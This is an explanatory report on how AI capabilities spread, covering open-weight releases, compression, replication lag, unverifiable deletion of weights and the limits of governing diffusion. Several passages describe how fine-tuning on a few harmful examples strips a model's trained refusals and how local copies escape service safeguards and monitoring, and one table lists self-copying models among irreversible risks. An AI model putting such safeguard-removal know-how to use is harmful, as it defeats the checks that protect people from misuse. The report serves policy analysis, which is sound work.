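# When the spread of an AI capability becomes irreversible, and what can still be governed afterwards

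## What spreads when an AI capability spreads

An AI capability is something that people can reliably get done with an AI system, such as translating a contract or writing a working software exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw in other software). A capability spreads, or diffuses, when more people become able to do it. Some capabilities stay inside the company that first developed them, some are sold to customers, and some end up in files that anyone can download. Governments and developers want to limit a few of them, chiefly those that help with cyberattacks, biological weapons or sexual abuse imagery. Their options depend on what has spread and who has it.

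When people talk about "a model getting out", they can mean the spread of its weights, of the know-how for training it, or of access to it. A model's weights are the file of learned numbers that make up the trained model. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, compares them to billions or trillions of numerical dials, which an algorithm adjusts during training until the model can produce humanlike text. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. The know-how for training is the data, code and engineering experience that produced the file, and most people who download weights have none of it. Access is only permission to send questions to a model on someone else's machines and read its answers.

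A capability may require more than a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model from the system around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content filters and web search. Extra software of this sort, called scaffolding, lets a model plan, use tools and work through a long task. Someone who has only the weights of a good exploit-writing model may therefore still need to set up scaffolding, though this seldom takes much work. For example, the download page for one large open model, Unsloth's *GLM-5.2-GGUF*, gives ready-made commands for connecting the weights to several agent programs.

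### Training and running

Developers begin training a leading model with pre-training, the largest phase, in which they feed it billions or trillions of examples. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this phase takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers then refine the model for particular kinds of work in post-training.

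Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, takes far less computation than training it. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report by a team at the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) and Tsinghua University, describes a model with 744 billion parameters, the individual numbers in the weights. The model uses about 40 billion of them for each token (a word or piece of a word), and the team trained the base model on 28.5 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, and running takes about two. Training therefore took roughly 7 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion), while an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 8 × 10¹³ (2 × 40 billion × 1,000). The model would have to write about 85 billion such answers to use as much computation as its training did. This estimate leaves out post-training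 and the extra computation that long texts require, but neither is nearly large enough to close the gap.

For a private user the tighter limit is memory. GLM-5 draws on a different selection of parameters for each token, so all 744 billion have to sit where the processor can reach them quickly. The sum is simple:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 750 billion parameters takes up about 1,500 gigabytes (GB) when each parameter is stored in 16 bits, 750 GB at 8 bits and about 190 GB at 2 bits. Storing parameters in fewer bits is called quantization. It works like rounding, so the model loses some accuracy as the file gets smaller.

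Real files are larger than the formula suggests. The *GLM-5* guide from Unsloth, a company that repackages open models for smaller machines, lists the full model at 1,650 GB, a 2-bit version at 241 GB and a 1-bit version at 176 GB. Thunder Compute's *How to Run GLM-5.2 Locally with Unsloth* attributes the excess to packagers keeping the most sensitive layers at higher precision. For GLM-5.2, a successor of about the same size, Unsloth reports almost no loss at 4 or 5 bits, but an accuracy of only about 82% at 2 bits and 76% at 1 bit. Whether a capability survives that much rounding has to be tested task by task.

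Thunder Compute, which rents out such machines, says that running GLM-5.2 takes at least four data-centre chips with 80 GB of memory each, or eight larger ones for the 8-bit version. A small firm can rent that much hardware, but not what a leading developer uses for pre-training. One server gives its owner the capability, but it can't serve a million people, because every additional user needs more computation. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, unveiled its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and stopped taking new subscriptions after three days because, as Krywko reports, demand had exceeded its computing capacity.

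### Routes of spread

A closed model's weights stay with the developer, so others can use the model only through the developer's service. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and alter. Many people loosely call such models "open source", although most releases leave out the training data and the training code. An open-weight release therefore spreads the model without most of the know-how for making it, though developers publish some of that know-how. The *GLM-5* report, for instance, describes how a memory-saving design did worse than the older one until the team changed a step in its training recipe.

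Publishing a model's weights is the most visible way a capability spreads. A developer posts the file on a hosting site such as Hugging Face, and others copy, compress and repost it. In one month, users downloaded a single third-party copy of one model, Unsloth's repackaged GLM-5.2, about 480,000 times. *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), published in the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, cites a ministry figure of more than 10 billion downloads for all Chinese open models. These figures count file transfers, not people, and one company can account for thousands of them.

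Weights can also get out without the developer's consent, if someone with legitimate access leaks them or an outsider steals them. Even a closed model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars is a file that can be copied, and Bengio and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A thief would not face the legal and commercial pressures that restrain the developer.

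Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It requires only those outputs, not the stronger model's weights, so some of a model's capabilities can spread even if its developer keeps the weights secure.

The remaining route is independent replication, in which another group trains its own model to the same level. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why this gets easier. As training methods and chips improve, a given level of performance costs less, so actors with smaller budgets can reach it (the access effect). The same improvements let the biggest spenders train something better still (the performance effect). Replication can therefore spread an old capability widely while the leader stays ahead. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites an estimate that the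 efficiency of language-model training doubles every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 13 months. At the central figure, a training run would need about a twentieth of the computation after three years, but the range is wide for a basis for policy, from about a seventh to about a hundredth.

### Fine-tuning and the loss of safeguards

Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Many are part of the developer's service, such as filters on questions and answers, monitoring for patterns of abuse, identity checks and account bans. These work because every request passes through the developer's machines. When someone runs downloaded weights on their own hardware, their requests don't pass through those machines, so these safeguards are lost from the day the weights are released. The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model.

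Trained refusals are different, because they are part of the weights and travel with them, but fine-tuning can remove them. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. It has ordinary uses, and a hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* presents that model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, so further training can add capability as well as redirect it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, and that an attacker can get the model itself to write them. Even well-meant fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens refusals. Z.ai co-wrote the framework and publishes open-weight models itself, so it has no evident motive to exaggerate the problem.

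Not everyone can do this, because fine-tuning the largest models takes a lot of computing power and skill. Tse and colleagues sort potential misusers into four tiers, from ordinary users who rely on off-the-shelf tricks to organisations with resources like a developer's own. But a professional team can strip out a model's refusals once and repost the result, and then ordinary users only have to download it.

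Developers have one sturdier option, which is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that such filtering resists hostile fine-tuning about ten times more effectively than defences added after training. Filtering does not help when users supply the missing information while using the model, for example by giving it documents to read. Closed models are also vulnerable to fine-tuning, because some developers let customers fine-tune them through the service, and customers have overridden refusals that way. In those cases, the developer can still close the customer's account.

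### The six stages of diffusion

How far a capability has spread can be put on a scale of six stages, each looser than the one before.

1. One developer has it. In 2025 an experimental OpenAI model solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level while the company kept it unreleased, as Bengio and colleagues recount.
2. Vetted users have it. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to selected security partners, who evaluated it in controlled settings, Tse and colleagues report. Wider access came later, and the weights last.
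3. The public has it through a controlled service. Anyone can use Anthropic's Claude through an app, but the weights stay on private servers.
4. A few uncontrolled holders have it, a holder being anyone who can use the capability without another party's permission. A foreign intelligence service that had copied a closed model's weights would be the plain case. It is a hypothetical one: Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. An undetected theft would leave the public record looking just the same.
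5. The weights are public but need server hardware. Moonshot AI put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face in early November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). With the 2.8 trillion parameters that Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page lists, the model takes about 1,400 GB even at 4 bits.
6. The weights are public and run on ordinary computers. Unsloth's *GLM-4.6* guide includes GLM-4.6V-Flash, a model of 9 billion parameters from December 2025. At 4 bits that is about 4.5 GB, which fits on a common laptop.

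A capability can skip stages or move through them quickly. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service in late October and promised to publish the weights by November 4, so the model went from controlled service to public weights in under two weeks.

The line between server hardware and ordinary computers is blurred and shifts over time. In a demonstration, Unsloth ran the most compressed version of GLM-5.2 on a Mac Studio desktop with 256 GB of memory. It produced about 21.6 tokens a second, a comfortable reading speed. Few households own such a machine, but anyone with the money can buy one in a shop. People without the hardware can pay a hosting company to run public weights. The host may impose its own checks, but its customers no longer depend on the original developer's service.

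### The least controlled copy

A capability's stage depends on the least controlled copy of any model that can do the job, however well guarded the best-known model is. A famous closed model might refuse to write exploits, while an obscure open-weight model with its refusals removed writes them as reliably as the closed model could. Exploit-writing is then at the open-weight model's stage, and tightening the closed model's filters changes little.

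OpenAI's model that reached gold-medal level in olympiad mathematics was unreleased in 2025, but Google's Gemini Deep Think reached the same level that year, so withholding the model did not confine the capability to OpenAI. In June 2026 Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2. Unsloth's download page reproduces its results, which include 91.0 on IMOAnswerBench, a test built from olympiad-style problems, against 83.5 for the closed Claude Opus 4.8. That test grades final answers, whereas the olympiad grades proofs. By the summer of 2026, then, a model with public weights could get the answers right, but the score alone does not show whether it could write the proofs. A stage of spread applies to a defined task, and the evidence for it has to come from a copy that does that task in the form people can get, with its refusals removed and, where hardware is short, after compression.

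A capability is partially diffused when it has spread beyond its developer but a gatekeeper or a scarce input still keeps some would-be users from it. A scarce input is something the task requires and few suppliers provide, such as advanced chips or synthetic DNA. A capability is fully diffused when no gatekeeper or scarce input remains and almost anyone who wants it can have it. Vetted access, controlled services, a handful of uncontrolled holders and weights that need a server are forms of partial diffusion. Weights that run on a laptop amount to full diffusion if the task needs only a computer, such as generating an image, but not if it ends in a laboratory, where the user still has to obtain the materials and know how to handle them. Copies can become impossible to recall long before diffusion is full.

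## When the spread of a capability cannot be undone

The spread of a capability is irreversible when nobody can bring the number of holders back down without unacceptable expense or harm. Without that qualification, the term could cover too much or too little. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, complains that irreversibility is poorly defined, since time runs one way and any loss is in some sense irreversible. Yet a government could in theory search every disk drive in its territory for copies of a model, though hardly any government would pay for that or accept the intrusion.

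Some capabilities also become less widespread on their own. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* separates effects that fade once people stop sustaining them from effects that someone has to reverse on purpose. Skills fade without practice, but copies of a model's weights remain until someone recovers them.

### A test with four conditions

A spread is reversible only if all of these are true:

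1. The authorities know every holder.
2. They can compel each holder to give the capability up.
3. They can verify that each holder has deleted every copy.
4. Nobody can soon rebuild the capability.

The authorities need to know every holder because any holder they miss can repost the file. This becomes impossible almost as soon as weights are public. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody can recall all copies of public weights, because people may have stored them locally or rehosted them elsewhere. Developers can't count on fixing those copies either. The host of a closed model can fix it for every user, but people who downloaded weights may keep running the flawed version for years.

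Knowing who holds a capability is of little use if no authority can compel them to give it up. A court can order a company in its own country to hand over its drives, but it has no such power over a foreign intelligence service. Holders who do hand over drives may still lie about what they kept, so verification matters.

Even if everyone cooperates with a recall and deletes the model, someone could later rebuild it using the published methods, the chips and the knowledge that such a model is possible. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training costs fell at the same rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost between $1.7 million and $33 million a year later. The estimate that Kembery cites works out to a factor of about 2.7 a year, slightly below that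 range. Even at a factor of 3, the cost would fall below $4 million after three years.

### Why nobody can verify deletion

Broadbent and Islam (2019) note in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* that nobody can prove a deletion with classical (ordinary digital) information alone, because the recipient could have copied it. *Proving Erasure* (2019) explains that when a server promises to erase a customer's data, its owner cannot show that no backup exists, because copying leaves no trace.

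Broadbent and Islam found a way to prove deletion using quantum states, which in general cannot be copied. The sender encrypts a message into such a state, and the recipient can later produce a string of ordinary digits proving that they have given up any chance of reading it. Broadbent and Islam compare this to handing back a locked safe without ever having had the key. Later work such as *Hybrid Encryption with Certified Deletion in Preprocessing Model* (2026) extends the method, and also starts from the premise that deletion of ordinary data cannot be proven. None of this helps with a model that someone has already run, because its numbers have been in ordinary memory in readable form, where they could be copied.

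An inspector can check that a particular device has wiped its memory. In a "proof of secure erasure", the device has to answer challenges that it could not answer in time without overwriting what it held. Older methods assumed that the device was cut off from outside help during the check. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) showed that the check can work even if the device can communicate with an outside helper, as long as that communication is relatively slow. Such a check could be useful in a data centre, but it can't rule out a copy on a different machine.

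Barnett extends the problem of proving deletion from single machines to states. Developers train a large model on many chips at once and save numerous checkpoints along the way, so copies exist in many places before anyone decides to delete the model. The weights of even a top open model fit on a drive the size of a paperback. Tamper-proof logs would help, but someone might still extract the weights by measuring the physical side effects of the computation, which would be much easier for the developer than for an outsider. Barnett calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem". A government that destroyed a dangerous model would therefore struggle to convince its rivals that it had.

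This is a strict standard, and people often act on less than proof. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive monitoring of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But those inspectors were looking for missiles, which are much harder to hide than a disk drive.

### Four thought experiments

Suppose an employee leaks a closed model's weights to five people in the developer's own country, and investigators identify all five within a day. No rival is close to training an equally capable model. Whether the leak can be undone then depends on whether any of the five kept a copy. If investigators are 95% sure, independently for each person, that no copy remains, they can be about 77% sure (0.95⁵) that none of the five has one. A government might accept that risk and keep watching them. With fifty recipients, the figure would fall to about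 8%. Barnett similarly thinks authorities might be able to stop a limited group from spreading the weights further, but would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had copied them again.

Next, suppose a developer deletes its only copy of a model, and everyone believes it has done so, but a rival can train an equivalent in six months. Although the file is gone permanently, the capability will return when the rival finishes training. The six-month delay may still be very valuable if people use it to repair software or write rules.

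Suppose that a model's weights are public, but the model is so large that only a few hundred organisations have machines that can run it. The spread becomes irreversible soon after the release, even though very few people can use the capability. A government that tracks advanced chips can still influence who else gets the machines to run it. That influence shrinks as memory gets cheaper and people compress the model further, since the downloaded copies will still exist and more people will have machines that can run them.

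Finally, suppose a model that finds flaws in software has public weights and runs on a laptop. Its spread is complete and irreversible, but defenders can still undo part of the harm. If software makers run the model first and patch every flaw it can find, people with copies will have much less to attack. They can still attack machines whose owners never installed the patches, and they can try the model on new code, so the protection lasts only while defenders keep checking that code before they ship it.

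The number of people who use an AI capability is a poor guide to whether its spread can be undone. A closed service may have hundreds of millions of users, but its developer can switch it off within hours, which ends the spread if nobody else has an equivalent model. When a foreign agency steals a copy of a model, only one more party has it, but nobody is likely to get that copy back.

### Points of no return

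Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, asks whether governments could still restrain AI development as a whole if they later decided that they must. Under the regime Barnett considers, governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, gather large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that lets people train powerful models with less computation. Barnett's paper lists 15 developments that could make this regime infeasible and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

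| Barnett's rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Continued progress in training efficiency; new kinds of AI, or gains from running models for longer; development of catastrophically dangerous models; release of such models; release of models that can operate and copy themselves without human help |
| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread across many small sites; failed restrictions on research; society's dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes |
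| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states' refusal of international verification; lack of deterrence and enforcement |

The top row consists of ideas and files. Chips belong mostly in the middle row, because inspectors can at least look for them, and a government that turns inspectors away can change its mind.

Surprisingly, merely developing a catastrophically dangerous model gets the same rating as releasing it. Barnett applies the term both to models that could do catastrophic harm themselves and to weaker ones that could help build such models or be modified into them. The rating is based on the fact that running a model takes only a few chips, far fewer than training it. Once the model exists, the authorities have to monitor small machines as well as enormous ones, and they have to keep doing so because they can't verify that the model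 has been deleted.

These ratings are one researcher's judgements, and the paper gives no scoring method. The text is sometimes more pessimistic than the table. For example, the table rates losing track of existing chips as "difficult" to reverse, but Barnett writes that their widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible. The table also gives development and release the same rating, although they differ in practice. A developer that trains a model and keeps it is one known holder under one country's law, whereas publishing the model can create thousands of unknown holders.

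Barnett also claims that governments will not see a point of no return before they pass it. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell before training a model what it will be able to do. Nor can anyone yet measure whether a system could set off dangerous AI development by itself. Barnett concludes that governments should act early rather than wait for clearer signals.

The publication of a model's weights has a known date, often announced beforehand, and everyone involved can know that it is final. They can't fully know what the weights will let people do once others have fine-tuned them and connected them to better tools. When a capability spreads through undetected theft or slow progress in training methods, there may be no visible date after which the spread can't be undone. Advice to act early doesn't help a government choose when to act, because it applies equally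 well in any year.

### Can people uninvent a technology?

A capability that nobody can withdraw might still die out. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that this could happen even to the atomic bomb, which is usually thought impossible to uninvent because the physics will always be in the textbooks. They argue that designers also rely on tacit knowledge, which people can't fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. If bomb design stopped and the old designers taught no successors, that knowledge would die with them, and anyone who wanted the weapon later would have to go through something like inventing it again. In the version of the article in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), they suggest a gap of about two generations.

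Part of their evidence comes from Los Alamos, the American laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. In 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems of designing one. Within about three years the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

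Another part comes from later bomb programmes. Mackenzie and Spinardi's newspaper summary of their work, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, recounts that the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design in June 1945. Soviet designers set out simply to copy it but took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Some of that time went on producing plutonium in a war-devastated country, so missing skill can't explain all of the delay.

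MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that later builders would know the task is feasible, could borrow skills from civilian reactors and conventional explosives, and might get by with a cruder bomb than earlier programmes wanted. They end up comparing tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a programme and gives others time to detect it. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, likewise treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of lasting disarmament, alongside dismantling materials and institutions.

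Little of this applies to model weights. In the 1990s, MacKenzie and Spinardi could treat tacit knowledge as the kind that people cannot store in a computer file, and as a major barrier to building human knowledge into intelligent machines. Training has since overcome that barrier for many tasks. Nobody can write down exactly how a model produces a working exploit, but anyone with the weights can copy that skill by copying the file, without an apprenticeship. An intact copy stored for two generations would work as well as it ever did, given a machine and software to run it. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists some of what a country needs for nuclear weapons, including enriched uranium or plutonium, chemists, processing plants and a test site. Someone who has a model's weights needs only a computer for tasks that can be done entirely on one.

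The know-how for training a model is a closer match to bomb design. Much of it belongs to people who have managed large training runs. Barnett says relatively few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, and Mackenzie and Spinardi put the number of fully experienced American bomb designers at no more than a few dozen. Thieves who take a model's weights get what it can do now, plus whatever they can add by fine-tuning, but not the know-how to build its successor. If training stopped for long enough, some of that know-how might even be lost.

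The concessions apply here too, probably more strongly. Everyone knows that training a powerful model is feasible, developers publish parts of their training methods, and many people practise the same skills on smaller models. If a model could do AI research well enough to train its own successor, the know-how would be in its weights, and the distinction between the model and the know-how would no longer hold. Barnett considers such a model catastrophically dangerous even if it could do no direct harm, and reports that AI companies are racing to automate their research.

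### One release is enough

When several developers have the same capability, its spread depends on the least cautious of them. Suppose that ten developers each have a 10% chance of publishing their weights. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.10)¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

or about 65%. To bring it down to 10%, each developer would have to cut its own chance to about 1%. The sum assumes that they decide independently. If they all follow the same law or the same safety tests, they will tend to decide alike, and the true figure will be lower.

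This result can occur even when everyone is careful and well-meaning. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) models a group in which everyone wants what is best for the world. Each member estimates the value of an action, with a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the action is in fact harmful by one standard deviation of the errors, each member has a 16% chance of mistaking it for a good idea. The chance that at least one member acts is about 50% in a group of four and 82% in a group of ten. The most optimistic member therefore determines whether the action happens, and the harm is worse when nobody can undo it.

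One example is the hydrogen bomb. In the late 1970s probably only four governments knew how it worked, and all four had kept it secret. Then the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine opposed to nuclear secrecy, pieced the mechanism together and published it. According to MacKenzie, the US Department of Energy went to court to stop the article but failed. The attempt drew attention to the article and in effect confirmed some of its guesses.

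The same arithmetic makes a recall difficult, because it needs every government with copies in its country to help. If copies sit in ten countries and each government is independently 90% likely to help, the chance that all ten help is only 35%. Bostrom and colleagues treat such vetoes as the reverse of the unilateralist's curse, since one party can block an action instead of taking it alone.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position share what they know, demand stronger evidence before acting alone, or defer to a group decision such as a majority vote. They admit that history may not support this advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most colleagues with the same security clearance would presumably have voted against it. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*,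 emphasizes this admission. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than their failures. The two sides disagree about whether lone releases usually do harm, but either way, if one of ten developers publishes a capability, the other nine cannot contain it by holding back.

### The value of waiting

If nobody can undo a release, a developer may have reason to delay it even when it looks worthwhile. This argument goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974). *Quasi-option value*, an OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis, explains it with a forest. The owner can clear the land for farming now, which is permanent, or wait and learn more about what the forest is worth. Quasi-option value is economists' term for the expected gain from waiting to learn more.

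This reasoning applies to a developer deciding whether to publish a new model's weights. Suppose that publication brings benefits worth 10 in each of two years, but the model has a 40% chance of being dangerous, in which case publication also does harm worth 40. A year of testing would show whether the model is dangerous. Publishing now is worth 20 − (0.4 × 40) = 4 on average, which is better than never publishing, worth 0. Waiting a year and publishing only if the model proves safe is better still, at 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. The quasi-option value is the difference between 6 and 4.

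Waiting, however, gives up the first year's benefit, which nobody can recover afterwards. If hospitals or security teams badly need the model now, so that this benefit is 15 instead of 10, publishing at once becomes the better choice, worth 9 against 6 for waiting. The OECD chapter describes the same trade-off in climate policy, where delay avoids irrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming to continue. It also reports a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary estimates of benefits right. A developer can ease the trade-off by offering the model as a controlled service during the year of testing, because users then get some of the benefit and the developer can still withdraw the model.

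Waiting is worth something only if people learn from it. If the test could not tell a safe model from a dangerous one, the developer in the example could do no better after a year than publish nothing, for a value of 0. Barnett's doubts about whether anyone can measure dangerous capabilities therefore weaken the case for a short delay to run tests, but not the case for withholding a model whose expected harm outweighs its benefits.

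A rival can also take this option away. If it publishes an equally dangerous model during the year of testing, the harm happens anyway, and the cautious developer has given up a year of benefits for very little. The value of a delay therefore depends on how long others would take to catch up.

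## How long a developer's lead lasts

A developer that withholds a model gains only the time others need to match it. This replication lag runs from a capability's first appearance to its appearance in a model the first developer does not control, usually an open-weight one. In 2026 the lag for general ability was about two to six months, depending on the date and how researchers measured it.

### Measuring the lag

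To compare models on a common scale, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines their results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It then finds when a closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score. The lag is the time between that date and the date the open-weight model reached the same score.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, does the same with an index from the firm Artificial Analysis. When Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, the model scored 337, a level that Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3 nobody had published a better open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Because the lag grows by a day every day until one comes out, an average over several months is more informative than a reading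 on one date. The lag also doesn't measure how much better the best closed model is. On December 3 that was Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368, and the lag would have been 93 days even if it had scored 500.

In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that open models had lagged the best closed models by an average of three months since January 2023. The underlying calculation gave 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and individual cases varied even more. An open model took about 14 months to match GPT-4, whereas Meta's open Llama 3.1 405B was about level with the best closed model in the summer of 2024. Raschka puts the same Llama model 71 days behind at its release. The two estimates for Llama differ partly because of the index used and partly because Epoch AI counts a model as having caught up if the remaining gap is not statistically significant.

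In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged behind closed ones by an average of four months so far that year. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It recalculated its capabilities index many times from resampled test results and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag would have been six months under a stricter test that required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's.

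The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that open models were falling further behind, because the earlier figure is an average over score levels and the later one an average over days, and four months is well inside the earlier figure's interval. Epoch AI's running list of its research on open models, *Open-weight models*, had no newer general estimate by the end of October 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a gap of five index points on September 1, smaller than the average of eight that Epoch AI had reported for January to May. Mozilla also estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate.

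Most of the leading open-weight models need server hardware, so these figures describe the time taken to reach the fifth stage of diffusion. For the sixth stage, Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the leading closed models within a year.

### What distorts a lag

Researchers usually measure the lag between a closed model and its open-weight equivalent from the closed model's public release, but the developer may have had the model for months by then. Epoch AI warns that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models, which makes the measured lag shorter than the developer's lead. If a developer uses a model privately for three months and an open-weight equivalent appears four months after release, the developer's lead was seven months.

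The choice of benchmark matters at least as much. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Lags measured on public tests are therefore also too short. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark belongs to a particular era, so it is a mistake to compare all past models on a single set of benchmarks.

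An overall index can also hide large differences between subjects. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* takes the date in its title from one headline index, on which the lag seemed to be shrinking to zero. Doubleword then repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks and found an average lag of just under five months, which had barely changed. Open models had caught up quickly in coding, from 15 months behind to one or two, but had fallen somewhat further behind on most other tests. On the predicted date, Raschka's count was 93 days. In cybersecurity, the lag was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. A government worried about one dangerous task therefore needs a measurement of the lag on that task.

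Results also depend on elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best, for example by giving it good tools or more time to reason. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.0 without extended reasoning and 142.4 with it. This 4.4-point difference is more than half the average gap between open and closed models at the time. Testers who set up an open model badly will therefore make the lag look longer than it is. They may also miss what the model will be able to do once users find better ways to run it.

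Release dates and chance add smaller errors to the measured lag. Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3.1 Pro as a service before it published the weights, and only the later date marks the start of uncontrolled use. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* points out that the first model to pass a given score has often had some luck. If testers run more closed models than open ones, closed models will get more of these lucky early results, and the lag will look longer than it is.

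### Staying ahead while capabilities spread

Even if the leading developer keeps its weights secure, falling training costs eventually let others catch up. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown split the process into two steps. Money buys computation, at a rate that depends on chips, and computation buys performance, at a rate that depends on training methods:

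b = f_h(i) and p = f_a(b), so p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money invested, b is the number of operations it buys and p is the performance of the trained model. Over time, the same investment buys more operations, and the same number of operations produces a better model. Smaller budgets therefore become enough for old capabilities (the access effect), while the biggest spenders move on to new ones (the performance effect). A developer can stay ahead for as long as it keeps investing and still lose its exclusive hold on each capability in turn.

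Leading developers can widen their lead by spending more and keeping their methods secret. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computation for GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 by 2023. It also published almost none of GPT-4's technical details, though it had described GPT-2 openly in 2019. A developer's lead shrinks when further improvement stops being useful. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now brings almost no benefit and latecomers can catch up.

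The richest developer will not always be the first to develop a capability. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-3. A small group could be the first to develop a dangerous capability in a specialised model like this, and governments would then have no leading company to watch.

### How long a smaller budget takes

If the cost of reaching a given level falls by a constant factor r each year, a model that costs C today will cost C ÷ rᵗ after t years. Someone with a budget of B can afford it once the cost has fallen to B, which takes

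t = ln(C/B) / ln(r)

years. For a model that costs $100 million and a budget of $1 million, C/B is 100. If costs fall threefold a year, the wait is ln(100)/ln(3) = 4.61/1.10, or about 4.2 years.

| Yearly fall in cost | Wait with $10 million | Wait with $1 million | Wait with $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 3.9-fold | 1.7 years | 3.4 years | 5.1 years |
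| 10-fold | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

The estimates that Barnett cites range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The examples from Pilz, Heim and Brown are near the slow end. The cost of training a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or about 3.8-fold a year. Two years after GPT-3 came out, the company Mosaic claimed to match the model's performance for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2-fold a year.

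Each tenfold cut in the follower's budget adds about two years to the wait if costs fall threefold a year, and under seven months if they fall sixtyfold. The wait is shorter if the follower's budget grows. If the budget doubles every year while costs fall threefold, the wait is the same as if costs fell sixfold and the budget stayed fixed. In the first example, this cuts the wait from 4.2 years to 2.6.

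The formula covers only the final training run. Followers also have to pay for staff, data and failed attempts. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computation for experiments than for final runs.

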